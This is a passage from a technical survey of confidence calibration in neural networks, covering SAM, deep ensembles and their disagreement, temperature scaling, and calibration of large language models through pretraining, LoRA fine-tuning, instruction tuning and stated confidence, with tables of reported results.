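| Small Vision Transformer, ImageNet | Ordinary | 71.4% | 0.097 | 0.037 |
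| | SAM | 75.4% | 0.018 | 0.017 |

SAM had the lower ECE before and after temperature scaling, and it was more accurate. After scaling, the difference in ECE was small for the ResNet-50 but substantial for the transformer. Focal loss and mixup fit the older finding better, because their ECE after scaling was about the same as cross-entropy's.

Tan and colleagues explain the benefit through entropy. If the label has probability $p$ at the original weights and $\tilde p$ at the shifted ones, they prove for a single example that

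$$L(\tilde w) \;\ge\; L(w) - \frac{1-\tilde p}{1-p}\,H(p) + H(\tilde p)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a two-way choice. Since $\tilde p$ is below $p$, the fraction is greater than 1, so the bound rewards uncertainty at the original weights more than it penalises uncertainty at the shifted ones.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the inequality also holds for the one-weight classifier above. Without weight decay, SAM makes that weight grow slightly faster than ordinary training does, because the loss is steeper at the shifted weight. Unlike label smoothing, SAM doesn't limit the margin. A better guess is that SAM reduces overconfidence by helping networks generalise. It raised accuracy on all three networks in the table, most on the transformer, which also had the largest fall in ECE. The ResNet-50 fits this guess less well, because its ECE more than halved while its accuracy barely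 rose.

Tan and colleagues also propose a variant, CSAM, which multiplies the loss of any example with $\tilde p$ above 0.5 by $(1+\tilde p)^{-\gamma}$. This weighting is the reverse of inverse focal loss, but it also lowered the ECE after temperature scaling, from 0.015 to 0.011 for the ResNet-50. The shape of the loss evidently doesn't reliably predict how well calibrated a network will be after temperature scaling.

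Two methods from 2026 aim to make correction after training unnecessary. *LiST* controls how much a network's outputs can change when the input changes slightly, and reports well-calibrated networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet without rescaling. *Calibration in One Go* treats the network's last layer as the correction and trains it alongside the other layers at a separate learning rate, which is the only extra setting. The method needs no separate calibration set.

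## Do ensembles of memorising networks measure uncertainty?

Averaging the probabilities of several networks lowers confidence on images they disagree about. Some people use only the averaged probability, which needs to be calibrated. Others use the disagreement itself to measure epistemic uncertainty, for example to decide which images to label next. An ensemble can be good for one of these uses and bad for the other, so each use needs its own evidence.

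### How memorised noise reappears on new images

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, relabelled CIFAR-10 images as animals or objects, then labelled 30% of the training cats as objects. They trained a wide ResNet until it fitted every label. On test images, it classified roughly 30% of cats as objects but made few such errors on other animals, although the training labels didn't show which animals were cats. The best possible classifier would call every cat an animal, because 70% of them have that label. The memorising network instead behaved as if it drew each cat's label at random, in the proportions found in the training data.

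The pattern also appears without added noise. AlexNet was right on only 56.5% of ImageNet test images, but it predicted "terrier" for 20.9% of all dogs, close to the true share of 22.4%. The pattern appears only if the network can tell the groups apart. Multilayer perceptrons, which confuse cats with dogs, did not reproduce the 30%, and neither did a ResNet whose training stopped before it had fitted the noise.

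If every network draws labels at random, the average of many networks should recover the label frequencies. But Nakkiran and Bansal measured the share of cats that one network misclassified, and that share is consistent with two kinds of ensemble. Perhaps 30% of the networks call any given cat an object, so the average vote for "object" is 0.3 on every cat, which is correct. Or perhaps all the networks call the same 30% of cats objects, so the average is 0 or 1 on every cat and the ensemble is as overconfident as a single network. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training image, would all make the same errors if they shared a training set, because nothing in them is random.

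Disagreement between the networks shows whether they make independent errors or the same ones. If each network mislabels 30% of cats, two networks disagree on 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of cats when their errors are independent, and never disagree when they mislabel the same cats. In both cases, each network's error rate is 42% on test labels with the same 30% noise.

### When disagreement equals the error rate

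Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, ran this kind of comparison on ordinary labels. They trained ResNets on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images until the networks fitted nearly all the training labels, then compared networks that differed in one or two sources of randomness. Their reported figures are averages over 100 networks.

| What differed between the networks | Test error | Disagreement between two networks |
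|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

Even networks with the same training images disagreed almost as often as they were wrong, so they were far from making identical mistakes.

Jiang and colleagues prove that if the networks' vote shares are calibrated, disagreement between networks equals test error on average over training runs. For example, on images for which 70% of the networks vote cat and 30% vote dog, two networks picked at random disagree 42% of the time. If the votes are calibrated, 70% of these images show cats and 30% show dogs. A random network is wrong on 30% of the cats and 70% of the dogs, so its error rate is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, which is also 42%. The same argument works for every other vote share.

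The rate at which two networks agree is therefore the accuracy that the votes predict for a single network. For networks trained from different starting weights, the predicted accuracy is 69.3% and the real accuracy is 66.3%, so the votes are overconfident by three points on average. For networks trained on different images, the votes are underconfident by about one point.

If an ensemble's vote shares are calibrated, the rate at which its networks disagree equals their error rate. The two rates can also be equal when the vote shares are miscalibrated, because overconfidence at one vote share can cancel underconfidence at another. Two networks can produce only vote shares of 0, 0.5 and 1, which make poor probabilities, but how often they disagree is a good estimate of the error rate.

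That estimate is attractive because it needs no labels. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that an ensemble's calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when people most want to know the error rate. Checking calibration on a new dataset requires labels, and anyone with labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that checking calibration requires labels, but think it may be safe to assume good calibration on data from the same source as the training data.

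### Average first, rescale afterwards

In practice, engineers average softmax probabilities rather than votes. As an earlier section showed, this lowers confidence even when the individual networks are already calibrated. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, work out the effect for two classes. Let $y$ be 1 or 0 and $p$ the probability that a network gives to $y = 1$. Their score is

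$$D(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[(y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\right]$$

which is zero for a calibrated network, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For the average $\bar p$ of $S$ networks,

$$D(\bar p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} D(p_s) - \frac{1}{S^2}\sum_{s,t}\mathbb{E}\left[(p_s - p_t)^2\right]$$

The last term is positive unless the networks always give the same probabilities. If every network is calibrated, their average is underconfident, and it becomes more underconfident as the networks differ more.

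Suppose two networks classify images into two classes, always with a confidence of 0.8, and each is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on 68% of images. When they agree, they are right with probability 0.64/0.68, or 94%, but their average confidence is still 80%. When they disagree, the average is 50%, which is correct. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, which turns 80% into 94% and leaves 50% unchanged, so applying it to the average calibrates the ensemble exactly. Fitting a temperature to each network separately would change nothing, because each is already calibrated.

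Rahaman and Thiery saw the same thing in ResNets trained on all of CIFAR-100.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 |
| Average of those networks | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each rescaled | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 |
| Average of the rescaled networks | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.859 |
| Average, then one rescaling | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.770 |

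Averaging well-calibrated networks gave the highest expected calibration error (ECE) in the table. The best temperature for an averaged prediction was below 1 in every experiment, so rescaling had to raise the ensemble's confidence. Applying one shared temperature to every network before averaging worked about as well as rescaling the average, provided the temperature was tuned for the averaged prediction. That temperature left the individual networks slightly overconfident, and averaging then removed the excess.

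Networks trained with mixup are often underconfident, and ensembling makes this worse. Single mixup networks trained on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images had an ECE of 0.070, and averaging the predictions of 30 such networks raised this to 0.139. Rescaling the averaged predictions with 50 held-out images lowered it to 0.033. Dropout at test time and SWAG, which also average many predictions, raised the ECE of mixup networks on the full CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets.

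### Cost, size and tuning

The cost of an ensemble grows in proportion to its size, but in the experiments with 1,000 images, most of the benefit came from the first few networks:

| Networks | ECE, average only | ECE, average then rescaled | Brier score, average then rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.073 | – | – |
| 4 | 0.124 | 0.034 | 0.415 |
| 8 | 0.134 | 0.030 | 0.410 |
| 15 | 0.139 | 0.032 | 0.406 |

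Rahaman and Thiery found that most measures levelled off at about 15 networks. Without rescaling, a larger ensemble was worse calibrated, because these networks were already underconfident.

The best settings for a single network are not always the best for an ensemble. An ensemble's cross-entropy is usually lower than its members' average by an amount that reflects their diversity, and tuning a single network ignores this diversity. In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) measured how much this matters, using ensembles of four or eight networks on photographs, news articles, molecular graphs and tabular data about forests.

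The clearest gain came from stopping all the networks early, at the point where the ensemble's held-out loss stopped improving, rather than stopping each one at its own best point. This lowered the ensemble's error rate and cross-entropy on every task. The networks trained for longer, and individually they generally became worse calibrated. Some of the overconfidence that comes from training too long is therefore harmless in an ensemble, because averaging removes it. Temperature scaling did not significantly improve these ensembles further.

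The results for weight decay were mixed. On three of the four tasks, the best weight decay for the ensemble was slightly weaker than for a single network. Using the weaker setting lowered the ECE from 0.009 to 0.006 on CIFAR-10, but on the forest data it raised the ECE from 0.001 to 0.004 while reducing the error rate from 3.31% to 3.16%. Trying ten values with an ensemble of eight also means training 80 networks, compared with 18 if an engineer tunes a single network and then trains the ensemble. Joint early stopping and joint temperature scaling add almost no computation.

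Held-out images can test the whole ensemble only if none of its networks trained on them. Every network therefore loses those images as training data, so the held-out set should be small. For temperature scaling, holding out 1–5% of the data usually worked best.

BatchEnsemble needs less memory than an ensemble of separate networks because its networks share most of their weights, and each multiplies them by its own small set of numbers. On CIFAR-10, the best version started these multipliers at random values of +1 or −1. It had an error rate of 7.9% and an ECE of 0.020, compared with 6.7% and 0.014 for four separate networks. When Fredsgaard and Schmidt started all the multipliers close to 1, the networks hardly differed and the ECE was 0.058.

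### Calibration under distribution shift

Temperature scaling gives the same confidence to the same logits, wherever the image came from. If a network's logits are as large on blurred photographs as on sharp ones, its rescaled confidence stays the same, even if its accuracy has dropped from 90% to 70%. An ensemble's confidence can fall if the blur makes its networks disagree, but not if the blur causes the same errors in all of them.

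In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues studied how well ensembles perform under distribution shift. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, report that this study and a later one found that ensembles give well-calibrated probabilities both on data from the original source and on other data.

Rahaman and Thiery's results are less favourable to plain averaging. They trained mixup networks on 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on images with added noise. The ECE was 0.066 for single networks and 0.151 for their plain average. Rescaling the average, presumably with a temperature chosen on clean images, reduced its ECE to 0.017. But the noise was mild. The ensemble was still right 65% of the time, compared with about 70% on clean images, so the result doesn't show that one temperature would work under a severe shift.

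Even on ordinary test images, the same ensembles did not lower their confidence enough as the images became less like the training data. Rahaman and Thiery sorted the test images by their distance from the nearest training image, using features learned without labels. The ensemble's entropy rose with distance, as it should, but its accuracy fell faster than its confidence.

Jiang and colleagues studied larger changes in the data using photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. They trained pairs of ResNets on one style and tested them on the others. When the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, the disagreement within each pair roughly matched the error rate in all but three of the twelve combinations of training and test style. The exceptions, which nobody could have identified without labels, were training on photographs and testing on cartoons or sketches,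 and training on sketches and testing on photographs.

### Training randomness and missing data

The networks in a standard ensemble all train on the same data, so their disagreement comes only from the randomness of training. Jain and Bates tested how much of the epistemic uncertainty this disagreement captures.

They used the bootstrap to imitate new training sets, giving each training example a random weight and refitting. For CIFAR-10, they made ten reweighted versions of the data and trained ten ResNets on each, plus ten more on the original data. They then split the mutual information into a part due to training randomness and a part due to changing the data. They did the same for ImageNet, 900 photographs of skin lesions, and news articles, with four networks per ensemble on ImageNet and ten on the others.

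The first two columns of figures compare each quantity with the part that comes from training randomness. The last column is derived from the first two and is only approximate, because the figures in those two are slopes of lines fitted across the test examples.

| Dataset | Effect of changing the data | Disagreement in an ordinary ensemble | Share of the total that the ensemble captures |
|---|---|---|---|
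| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 78% |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 61% |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 54% |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.88 | 62% |

Training randomness was the larger part on every dataset, and ordinary ensembles captured most of it. They also ranked the test examples in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.96.

Jain and Bates also prove that the bootstrap total approaches the Bayesian mutual information as the data grow. The proof assumes that the model is correct and that only one setting of the weights fits best, which they admit is doubtful for deep networks. If training always found that one best setting, the random start would make no difference, and the part of the total that comes from training randomness would be zero. That was the largest part of the total they measured, so the theorem applies to a setting unlike their experiments.

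They suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data. This is sensible advice for improving predictions, but it is hard to reconcile with interpreting disagreement among the networks as missing knowledge, because a larger ensemble contains no new information about the images.

### An ensemble as a substitute for a wider network

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, interpret disagreement between models differently. They study random features regression, which trains only the last layer of a two-layer network. Each model has more random features ($D$) than training examples ($N$), and uses the smallest weights that fit every example exactly. All the models share the same training data.

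They prove that the average of infinitely many such models gives the same prediction at every input as one infinitely wide model, $h_\infty$. The variance between models is then

$$\text{Var}[h(x)] = \mathbb{E}\left[(h(x) - h_\infty(x))^2\right]$$

so it measures how much the prediction would be expected to change if the model became infinitely wide. That is a question about the size of the model and not about the data.

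The theorem's assumptions are fairly weak. Extreme feature values must be rare, and the features must be varied enough to fit any set of training values. Rectified linear units don't strictly meet the second condition, but arbitrarily close smooth approximations do. With a small penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the weights, the two predictions differ by at most a constant times $\lambda$.

Disagreement does have a Bayesian meaning if the features are Gaussian. The variance is then

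$$\text{Var}[h(x)] = \frac{c\, r^2(x)}{D - N - 1}$$

where $r^2(x)$ is the uncertainty that a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian regression model, would report at $x$, and $c$ is the same for every input. Disagreement then ranks the inputs correctly, but its size depends on the width. With 100 training examples, going from 201 features to 10,101 divides the variance by 100 without adding any data. With rectified linear features, six training points and 200 features per model, the ensemble's variance was not even proportional to the Gaussian process's.

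Dern and colleagues also compared ensembles with single models that had the same total number of weights. On California house prices, the two had nearly identical errors, both for random features models with 12 training examples and for fully trained perceptrons with 12,000. When the models in the ensemble had fewer features than training examples, their average no longer matched the single model.

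This theory follows experiments that Abe and colleagues published in 2022. According to Dern and colleagues, these experiments compared, for example, four ResNets with one ResNet four times as wide. The larger network tended to improve on the same images on which the small networks disagreed, both for images from the original source and under distribution shift.

The theorem is about averages of raw outputs, whereas an ensemble of classifiers averages probabilities after the softmax. A wide network that has memorised its training set can still have logits that are too large, and averaging the probabilities can lower its confidence. The theorem is therefore a stronger objection to using the ensemble's variance as a measure of missing knowledge than to using its averaged probabilities.

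### Disagreement that disappears

How much an ensemble disagrees also depends on what counts as one member. Suppose four networks give a photograph a 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01 probability of showing a cat. The average is 0.5 and the mutual information is 0.637. If we group the networks into two pairs, each with one network that gives 0.99 and one that gives 0.01, and treat each pair as a member, both members give an average of 0.5. The mutual information is then zero, even though the overall average is still 0.5 and the regrouping added no information about the photograph.

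Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, tested this by dividing 24 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 into increasingly large groups, from 24 single networks, to 12 pairs, up to two groups of 12. On photographs of house numbers, which don't belong to any CIFAR-10 class, the mutual information between the groups shrank as the groups grew. Mutual information also became slowly worse at distinguishing these photographs from CIFAR-10 images.

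Wider networks showed a similar effect without any grouping. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten perceptrons on handwritten digits and increased their width. Accuracy hardly changed, but the networks disagreed less on ordinary digits, ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing. Disagreement became slightly better at distinguishing clothing from digits, so it can fall and still rank unfamiliar images above familiar ones. But a threshold for flagging unfamiliar images that works for narrow networks would fail for wide ones, because their disagreement may never reach it.

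Kirsch's proposed explanation is that a wide network already averages over many smaller networks inside it. Ten subnetworks that Kirsch extracted from a single wide perceptron disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. Subnetworks extracted from large ImageNet networks had mixed results. Those from the ResNets ranked uncertain images better but had higher calibration error. Kirsch notes that these findings fit the explanation but don't prove it.

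### Errors that every network shares

An ensemble can't detect a mistake that all its members make, because they don't disagree about it.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show this in regression. They generated data from a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where there is a lot. Ten regularised networks all smoothed over the oscillations. Because they made the same error, their predictions differed little, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low where the predictions were worst. Each network also estimated the variance of the noise, and this estimate included the error. If the true noise is zero and a network's prediction is always off by 0.5, the variance that fits best is 0.25, which looks like noise in the data. More data or a more flexible fit would have removed the error, so it was epistemic.

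Jiménez and colleagues also measured how much the predictions would vary with new training data. Because they knew how the data were generated, they could draw 20 fresh training sets and train ten networks on each. The predictions of these 200 networks varied more than those of the ordinary ensemble, which reflected only randomness in training. Bootstrapped ensembles also underestimated this variation, because resampling the same examples can't fully imitate drawing new ones. They recommend treating an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound and checking separately for shared errors, using held-out data or expert knowledge.

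## Does the same explanation hold for large language models?

A large language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first pretrain a base model on a large collection of text, using cross-entropy with the actual next token as the label. They may then fine-tune it on a small set of examples for one task, or turn it into a chat assistant through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. These stages differ in how often the same data is reused and in what is rewarded, so memorisation may explain overconfidence in one stage but not in another.

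For a large language model, "confidence" can mean either a value computed from the probabilities the model gives to its answer or the number it writes when prompted to rate its confidence. The two can differ a lot for the same answer.

### Pretraining

Developers usually train a model on most of its pretraining text only once or a few times, so the loss on that text stays close to the loss on new text. If overconfidence follows the gap between training and test error, base models should be well calibrated.

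On the whole, base language models are well calibrated. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six base models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Five had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.040 and 0.066, and the sixth had 0.103.

Open-ended answers are harder to test, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. For *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and used the largest group's share as the confidence. Nearly all the base models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion weights, were well calibrated on trivia and mathematics when they answered in a word or a sentence. Their calibration error did not correlate with their accuracy, so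 larger models were not more overconfident.

The explanation extends the argument of Błasiok and colleagues that training removes any error a simple correction could fix. A language model can make such a correction only if it can predict, before writing the first token, how likely it is to give each answer. It can't predict this when it reasons step by step. Base models that reasoned this way were underconfident on school mathematics. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 samples gave a different answer.

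Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, also argue that miscalibration is small after pretraining. Suppose the texts to which a model gives a probability above some threshold have 70% of its total probability but make up only 60% of real text. If we multiply their probabilities by $s$ and rescale everything to sum to 1, the slope of the loss at $s = 1$ is $0.7 - 0.6 = 0.1$. Lowering $s$ slightly below 1 would therefore reduce the loss, so training should already have made this adjustment.

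Good calibration does not prevent errors. According to Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates is calibrated, but the date it gives will almost always be wrong.

### Fine-tuning on small datasets

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each pretrained weight matrix and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, $BA$, which are the only weights it trains. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, it trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

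Even so, a LoRA adapter for a model with 8 billion weights can have over 4 million trainable weights, and engineers often train it on a few thousand questions or fewer. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on six sets of common-sense, science and reading questions. They trained for 5,000 steps of four questions each, so small datasets were repeated many more times than large ones. The table shows errors for ordinary LoRA with weight decay, and all confidences are computed ones.

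| Dataset | Training questions | Passes | Test error | ECE, ordinary LoRA | ECE, deep ensemble | ECE, sparse Bayesian LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 640 | 31 | 0.306 | 0.298 | 0.287 | 0.078 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 18 | 0.323 | 0.306 | 0.278 | 0.070 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,251 | 9 | 0.148 | 0.135 | 0.119 | 0.033 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 2,258 | 9 | 0.254 | 0.230 | 0.187 | 0.029 |
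| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 4 | 0.184 | 0.153 | 0.140 | 0.037 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | 2 | 0.123 | 0.059 | 0.052 | 0.011 |

After 31 passes, the ECE of ordinary LoRA was 97% of its test error, so the model was almost certain of every answer. The share falls steadily down the table, to 48% after two passes. The memorisation view predicts this pattern, which looks much like that of the image classifiers.

The pattern is less clear for the newer Llama-3.1-8B. Its ECE under ordinary LoRA was between 77% and 86% of the test error on all six datasets, with no trend by dataset size. Either this model memorises in fewer passes, or something besides repetition makes it overconfident. Training errors would help show which explanation is right.

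The ensembles helped surprisingly little. On Llama-3.1-8B they lowered the ECE by at most 0.03, although they were slightly more accurate than the single adapters. The members share all their pretrained weights, so they probably make many of the same mistakes.

The sparse Bayesian method of Zhang, Ren and colleagues did much better. The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ simple pieces, where $r$ is the rank, and the method multiplies each piece by a random switch:

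$$\Delta W = \sum_{j=1}^{r} z_j\, b_j a_j, \qquad z_j \in \{0, 1\}$$

The method learns the weights together with the probability that each switch is on. To answer a question, it draws ten sets of switch settings and averages the predictions, which is a form of Bayesian averaging. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ECE was between 0.018 and 0.078, compared with 0.070 to 0.170 for ordinary LoRA. The method adds only 520 trainable parameters, but answering takes six to eight times as long.

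Zhang, Ren and colleagues also merged related training sets, and finally all six, which gave 20,652 questions. ECE and cross-entropy generally fell, but the researchers warn that this doesn't prove more data was the cause. If the merged runs were also 5,000 steps long, the model saw each question in the full set about once, instead of up to 31 times. More data and less repetition would both reduce overconfidence, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

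*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) learns a distribution over the entries of $A$ and $B$ themselves. Two small random matrices, one for $A$ and one for $B$, control this distribution, and the method averages the predictions from four samples. The next table compares it with ordinary LoRA and temperature scaling on Llama-2-7B.

| Dataset | ECE, ordinary LoRA | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, Bayesian-LoRA |
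|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 0.308 | 0.128 | 0.049 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.261 | 0.046 | 0.092 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.089 | 0.047 | 0.053 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 0.249 | 0.063 | 0.030 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.098 | 0.072 | 0.057 |
| BoolQ | 0.074 | 0.025 | 0.021 |

Scaling with a single temperature removes much of the calibration error, and it works better than the Bayesian method on the two ARC datasets. An ensemble of snapshots from one training run helped far less, with an ECE of 0.252 on the small WinoGrande set and no improvement on ARC-Challenge.

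The first column may exaggerate the problem. Lin and colleagues write that they stopped every method at its lowest held-out loss, but ordinary LoRA had a test loss of 2.75 on the small WinoGrande set. Each question there has two options, so giving each option a probability of 50% would produce a loss of 0.69. Proper early stopping should have done better than 2.75. They also trained with label smoothing, which lowers confidence on its own.

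The gains were smaller on larger models and harder questions. On competition mathematics, Bayesian-LoRA lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-14B from 0.122 to 0.058, and that of the newer Qwen3-30B from 0.090 to 0.063. Under distribution shift, models remained poorly calibrated with every method. After fine-tuning on OpenBookQA's elementary science questions, Llama-2-7B had an ECE of 0.352 on law questions with ordinary LoRA, 0.227 with temperature scaling and 0.165 with Bayesian-LoRA. On engineering questions, a Laplace approximation applied after training gave the lowest ECE, 0.128, compared with 0.161 for temperature scaling and 0.204 for Bayesian-LoRA.

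### Instruction tuning

Chat assistants are overconfident even on questions they were not fine-tuned to answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the six base models with their instruction-tuned versions, first with the same plain prompt and then in the chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. The table shows the ECE of the computed confidence on MMLU.

| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
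|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning raised the average ECE from 0.062 to 0.193, and the chat format raised it to 0.220, although accuracy improved at both steps. The smaller Gemma model was wrong on 42% of the questions in the chat format and had an ECE of 0.42, as if it were practically certain of every answer. (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say that they scored the probabilities of all four options. A fully certain model would then have an ECE of only 0.21, so the table probably covers the chosen answers alone.)

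In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same deterioration on open-ended questions. They computed confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer. They then fed the tuned model's answers to its base model and used the base model's probabilities instead. On trivia questions, this lowered the ECE from 0.173 to 0.031 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.341 to 0.112 for Qwen2.5 7B. The answers were identical, so all of the improvement came from the change in confidence.

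However, the base-model method does not remove all of the calibration error. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it only reduced the ECE for Llama 3.1 from 0.453 to 0.246. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.046 but, unlike the base-model method, needs labelled answers.

### Confidence stated in words

Most users never see token probabilities, so the confidence that a model states in its answer matters more to them. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked eleven models to state their confidence numerically on six sets of questions. Five were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and six were ordinary chat models. Average stated confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%.

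The average hides both overconfidence and underconfidence. The table compares logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test with reading questions from a college entrance test. Each cell gives accuracy, then stated confidence.

| Model | Type | Logic puzzles | Reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | Reasoning | 97%, 82% | 98%, 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 97%, 98% | 99%, 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 45%, 71% | 99%, 83% |
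| GPT-4o | Chat | 36%, 86% | 93%, 79% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Chat | 34%, 89% | 84%, 86% |

Models' confidence changes less than their accuracy as questions get harder, so they tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have long known the same effect in people. The effect is hard to explain by memorisation. Nearly all the models were underconfident on SciQ, a set of easy science questions, even though Michael and colleagues think the answers were quite likely in the training data.

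To vary only difficulty, they asked each model to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die, and to give the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. Official life tables provide the true probabilities. The models' probabilities averaged 34% for the one-year range, where the true probability was 10%, and 81% for the twenty-year range, where it was 92%. Reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 on this test, compared with 0.150 for chat models.

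Some of that advantage came from memorised life tables. An automated judge found strong signs that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had used specific values from them in about 71% of their answers. Memorising correct probabilities improves calibration, unlike memorising one label per case, which harms it. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no signs of using the tables and still had an ECE of 0.040, so recall can't fully explain the advantage.

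Michael and colleagues found that the confidence a model states and the confidence computed from its output probabilities performed similarly for GPT-4o and two Llama models, with stated confidence often slightly better. They note that the comparison is unfair after step-by-step reasoning, because once a model has written that the answer is C, the probability of the letter C is close to 1 whatever the quality of the reasoning. Tan, Yang and colleagues found that stated confidence gave Llama 3.1 8B a lower ECE on Natural Questions (0.269 against 0.453) but a higher one on MMLU (0.201 against 0.107).

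Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got much worse results for stated percentages, with an average ECE of 0.61 for tuned models in the chat format and 0.39 for base models. This is partly because they asked about each of the four options separately, so a model that tends to approve any option it is given gets three out of four wrong. When they presented the options as the model's own answers, its confidences in the four summed to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the method. Michael and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for probabilities that sum to 1.

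### Memorisation or reward?

Instruction tuning usually begins with example conversations and cross-entropy, then moves on to training that rewards good answers. The second kind can produce overconfidence without any memorisation. Suppose that, on everything a model can learn from a question, answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. If the model instead earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and picks A with probability $q$, its expected reward is

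$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. Unlimited fresh data would not change this.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers only. On a 2024 competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of its ECE due to overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The paper also states that the best possible model puts all its probability on a single correct solution. A model can earn the maximum reward that way, but any mixture of correct solutions earns the same reward, so the reward does not require the model to favour one.

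Experiments that compare kinds of training also suggest that the reward contributes to overconfidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compares three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and one fine-tuned on example conversations with cross-entropy were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained further to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, was much worse calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a finding by Leng and colleagues that the models used to score answers during reinforcement learning often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

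Benchmark scoring also encourages models to guess when they are unsure. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that calibration will keep getting worse in training until developers measure it.

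There is also some evidence for memorisation. Tan, Yang and colleagues tested checkpoints of the open model Olmo 2 after successive stages of tuning and found that every stage had harmed calibration. The first stage of such tuning normally uses cross-entropy, so rewards can't be the only cause. They also cite earlier work in which overconfidence grew with the number of weights trained, as one would expect if the model memorised its tuning examples. A direct test would compare the model's confidence and accuracy on the tuning examples with those on new ones, as Carrell and colleagues did for images.

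Neither account easily explains another result from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. They showed models the same answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, then asked how likely it was to be right. Stated percentages were 18 points higher on average when the answer was presented as the model's own, and ratings in words, converted to numbers, were 27 points higher. GPT-5.2, the newest model they tested, showed gaps of 11 and 22 points. The model had memorised the same information about the question in both cases. Presenting the answer as the user's is therefore a simple way to reduce overconfidence without retraining.

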